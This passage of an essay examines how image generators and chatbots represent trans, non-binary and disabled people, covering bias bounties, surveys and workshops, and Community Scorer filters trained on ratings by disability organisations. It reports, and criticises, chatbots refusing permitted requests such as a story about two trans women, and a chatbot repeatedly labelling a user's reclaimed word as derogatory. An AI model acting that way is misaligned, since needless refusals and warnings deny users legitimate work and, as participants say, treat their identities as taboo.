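A bias bounty, or harm bounty, is open to a much larger group. A company asks the public to find harmful output, then uses its own scoring rules to decide how serious each finding is. Twitter held one in 2021 for the software that cropped users' pictures. Some members of Queer in AI took part and were disappointed that the scoring rules missed common harms to queer people. Queer in AI then held a workshop at a 2022 conference on fairness in computing, where nine teams criticised and redesigned such bounties. Dennler,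 Ovalle and colleagues analysed the results in *Bound by the Bounty* (2023).

Six of the nine teams discussed risks to people who take part in bounties. Someone who reports a harm they have experienced may out themselves, and anyone who searches for degrading pictures of their own community has to look at them. Three teams thought bounties favour people with technical knowledge. Participants also doubted that bounties would serve small groups. A company that ranks harms by how many users they affect will always put a problem with the term "two-spirit" near the bottom.

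One team wanted local youth centres to look after the data, with technology companies providing "tooling, not governance". Dennler and colleagues conclude that a bounty can't be an effective audit unless the affected community owns it. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, because only two of the nine teams discussed ownership and the workshop didn't run a bounty. A bounty run by a company could at least have found the nude pictures of 2022 before the public did. The better reason for community ownership is that a company can ignore a report it doesn't like, whereas a community organisation could publish it.

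### What trans and non-binary people wanted from language models

For the 2025 study *Amplifying Trans and Nonbinary Voices*, Ungless and colleagues consulted people much more extensively. They first tested chatbots and read real conversations to identify likely harms. They then ran the survey, and 104 people completed its second part. They also held five online workshops with 20 trans or non-binary experts who worked in research, advocacy or support services. The experts received $750 for a three-hour session. Only six of them described themselves as exclusively white.

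The survey reached people who were nearly absent in 2023. Thirty-four respondents selected "trans woman" and 29 selected "trans man". One wrote in "Two-Spirit", as did one of the experts.

Participants saw a refusal to discuss trans people as a form of erasure. One survey respondent worried it would imply that these topics "are taboo". An expert said it treats trans and non-binary people as "inherently controversial or taboo, and unable to be discussed". The team had asked a chatbot for a story about two transgender women, and it declined on the grounds that it shouldn't write anything sexually suggestive. DALL·E 2 had rejected a prompt for an image of a trans person stroking a dog, apparently for the same reason.

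The survey results were similar. Respondents chose how a model should handle four disputed topics, including access to bathrooms and medical care for people under 18. On each topic, at most six of the 104 wanted it to refuse, and the most popular answer was to present both sides and endorse the one that supports trans people.

Respondents were more open to notices than the 2023 results might suggest, at least for slurs. If a user's reason for typing a slur was unclear, 81 of the 104 thought the model should point out that the word is derogatory, without repeating it. If the user was clearly reclaiming the word, 51 still thought so. But in one conversation the team read, a user explained that they were on oestrogen and didn't mind a particular slur, and the chatbot kept calling it derogatory. This is close to what people feared offensiveness warnings would do, which is tell trans people that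 their own words for themselves are offensive.

Another respondent wanted a label on all creative work by AI, "ESPECIALLY when it is about a marginalised identity", because an AI has never lived as one of the people it describes. Because this label is about the AI, it avoids the stigma of a warning about the people in the picture. But a service that labelled only pictures of trans people would still be treating them unequally.

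The study supports the 2023 finding that people object to disappearing from a system's output. It supports the other findings less strongly, because nobody rated a rule that deletes "transgender" from a prompt, or a warning triggered by the word. Ungless led both studies, so they aren't fully independent. Refusal also wasn't among the experts' main concerns. Their votes produced four priorities: models should contradict harmful input, include people who aren't white or Western, avoid misinformation, and not help turn trans people into a political weapon.

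The study also gives a better idea of what a good depiction would be. Fifty-nine of the 104 respondents thought a story about a trans character should focus on their transition less than half the time, and only five thought it should be more than half. One respondent asked for "human stories that don't emphasize their trans identity". The equivalent picture would show a trans woman at a corporate event, with the event as the subject.

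### A comparison with disability

Disabled people have a similar complaint about image generators. In *"They only care to show us the wheelchair"*, Kelly Avery Mack and colleagues had focus groups assess generated pictures of disability. *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (2024) followed up by measuring how often wheelchairs appear, and found them in nearly every picture of "a person with a disability", though the prompt hadn't mentioned them. Wheelchairs seem to work like pride flags here, as visual shorthand for an identity that isn't visible in many of the people who hold it.

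The follow-up also tried a remedy that keeps the identity term, asking for a disabled person while using a negative prompt to steer the generator away from "wheelchair". A user could likewise ask for a "nonbinary person" and put "pride flag" in the negative prompt, which is nearly the opposite of putting "nonbinary" itself there. But somebody has to know which stereotype to exclude, and excluding wheelchairs would also remove the many disabled people who use them.

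Software cannot reliably assess the results. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared DALL·E 3 with Stable Diffusion XL, whose developers had done less to prevent harmful depictions. Automatic analysis rated Stable Diffusion XL's pictures of people with mental disorders as more negative than DALL·E 3's, but human raters thought DALL·E 3's were more negative. DALL·E 3 drew more detailed scenes, and Tian and colleagues suggest that this detail can add emotional depth but also reinforce stereotypes. A developer who relied on the software could have concluded that DALL·E 3's safeguards had worked.

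### Teaching a filter what a community wants

If generic software misjudges such pictures, a developer could train software on the judgements of the people concerned. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes an attempt to do this with three disability organisations. Two are in Kenya, one for people with vision impairments and one for people of short stature. The third represents little people in the United States.

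Each organisation first chose about 400 real photographs that showed its community as it wished to appear, and wrote a description of each. One of the Kenyan organisations, which represents more than 3,000 learners with vision impairments, held a workshop for 16 people and then consulted more than 50 in schools and other places around the country. This took three months and gave the person leading the work clear priorities, such as showing learners with their hands correctly placed on a device and studying alongside sighted classmates.

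The researchers then used three generators to draw each of 100 descriptions, producing about 300 pictures per community. The community's lead rated the pictures from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). The team used these ratings to train a fairly small image-reading language model, which they call a Community Scorer, to predict the lead's score for a new picture. One community supplied fewer than the full 300 ratings, and its scorer was unreliable.

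To test the scorers, the team wrote 40 new prompts for each community, generated 90 to 120 pictures, and had the same leads rate them. The table uses Kendall's tau to show how well three automatic methods agreed with the leads about which pictures were better, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relationship.

| Community | Same model without the ratings | LLaVAScore, a general-purpose measure | Community Scorer |
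|---|---|---|---|
| Blind and low-vision people, Kenya | −0.05 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| People of short stature, Kenya | −0.06 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Little people, United States | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

If no pictures tied, a tau of 0.50 would mean that the scorer and the lead put 75% of pairs in the same order. A tau of 0.22 would mean 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. The model was useless without the ratings, so training on them clearly helped. Its advantage over LLaVAScore was consistent but not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

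They also used the scorers as filters, keeping only pictures with a predicted score of 4 or 5. The untrained model let through 95% to 100% of the pictures that the leads had rated as bad. The Community Scorers let through 20% to 50% of them and kept 69% to 90% of the good ones.

What users would see after filtering depends on the generator. Let b be the share of bad pictures before filtering, r the share of those that the filter keeps, and k the share of good pictures that it keeps. Leaving out middling pictures, the share of bad ones afterwards is

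b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × k).

If a scorer lets through 35% of bad pictures and keeps 80% of good ones, which is near the middle of the results, filtering reduces the share of bad pictures from 50% to 30%, but only from 90% to 80%. A scorer like this is therefore useful for a generator that is already fairly good, but if the generator almost always fails, most of the pictures left after filtering will still be bad.

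A developer could also use the scorer during training, by removing badly rated images from the training data or by rewarding the generator for pictures that score well. This would improve the generator itself, which is much closer to what respondents wanted in 2023.

### Would such a filter escape the objections?

A Community Scorer avoids most of the problems with term suppression. It reads the prompt but doesn't change it, so it can't turn a request for a "transgender woman" into a picture of a cisgender woman by deleting a word. It can reject a degrading picture and accept a good one from the same prompt. An organisation that the community has reason to trust sets the standard, and stigma is less likely when the community being depicted has chosen what counts as a bad picture.

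A filter that scores generated images could still end up refusing a prompt. If every picture for "two-spirit" scores badly, the filter will block them all and the user will get nothing. The service could keep generating pictures until one passes, but with a poor generator and an imperfect scorer, that picture may well be bad too.

The filter could also narrow how a group appears. The 2025 study distinguishes harms in a single response from harms that appear only across many. One thin trans character is harmless, but a model that almost never writes a fat one erases people. A scorer judges one picture at a time, so it can't detect that every trans woman has a beard, or that none does. If the lead slightly preferred conventional-looking women, the filter might remove nearly all the others. The scorers' developers acknowledge that diversity needs a separate measure.

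Deciding who may speak for the community is harder. The researchers relied on one lead per organisation because the lead had earned that authority through months of consultation. But no other members rated the pictures, so the test measures only agreement with the lead. One person's judgement can also change over time. When the lead for the blind and low-vision community rated some pictures again six months later, the two sets of ratings agreed only moderately (weighted kappa 0.54). After reviewing the changes, the researchers think the lead had mostly become better at spotting errors.

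Trans and non-binary people have no single organisation that could appoint such a lead, and they disagree about a lot. The 2023 respondents were split over offensiveness warnings, and in 2025 respondents split exactly in half over whether a language model should ever produce a reclaimed slur. A trans woman, a non-binary person and a two-spirit person might each want their own scorer, and a method that trains one per community could provide that. Developers would then have to decide whose scorer to use for a picture that shows all three, or let the user choose.

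No published study appears to have tried the method on gender, and parts of it wouldn't transfer easily. A lead can check whether a blind student is holding a cane properly, but being non-binary involves no equipment that could be checked this way. A rater who tried to judge whether someone "looks non-binary" could therefore end up teaching the scorer a stereotype. Raters could instead judge the rest of the picture, such as whether the person is dressed for the occasion and has an ordinary role in the scene. Some of the Kenyan lead's priorities were of this kind.

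The scorers also lack training on the failures that matter most here. To spare the leads from rating upsetting pictures, the researchers screened out sexualised ones and tried to remove any that erased the disability or demeaned the person, such as by giving someone with dwarfism pointed ears. A version for trans people would have to catch nudity and erasure, so someone would need to rate such pictures, or the developer would need a separate nudity check.

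Collecting photographs also brings back the privacy problem. The disability organisations' collections show identifiable people, including children, and each organisation controls who can see its collection. A similar collection of photographs of trans people could endanger them if it leaked. Since the leads rated generated pictures, a trans organisation might be able to write the descriptions without collecting any photographs. But it would lose the discussions of real pictures in which the disability organisations worked out what they wanted.

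For the rating sessions, the researchers first considered asking leads which of two pictures was worse. But when one picture infantilised a disabled person and the other left out the disability, leads considered both equally poor and couldn't consistently rank one below the other. Anyone who defends term suppression as the lesser harm assumes that a degrading picture is worse than no recognisable picture at all, a ranking these leads couldn't make.

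### People who want no such technology

One of the four people interviewed in 2023 thought nobody should use image generators. Better training data, editing tools and Community Scorers would not satisfy this person, because they all make the technology more useful. Interviewee C worried about models producing images "of people out of nothing without involving the people", and a more realistic generator would arguably make that worse.

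Some teams at the Queer in AI workshop also questioned whether certain AI systems should exist. One said that the right answer to an audit is often "you should not be doing this", which is hard for people to accept. Participants imagined a bounty run by a coalition of researchers and affected communities, in which the communities could veto a system. Companies rarely offer people that choice, and when they ask only how to improve a product, they have already decided that it will exist.

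A veto would also bind people who want the pictures, including interviewees A and B. If an organisation vetoed only pictures of trans people, those two would be refused just as they might have been by a company's filter, although their own community would have made the decision. Vetoing the whole generator would at least treat everyone alike, but several interviewees thought its use was inevitable, and no trans organisation has the power to stop it.
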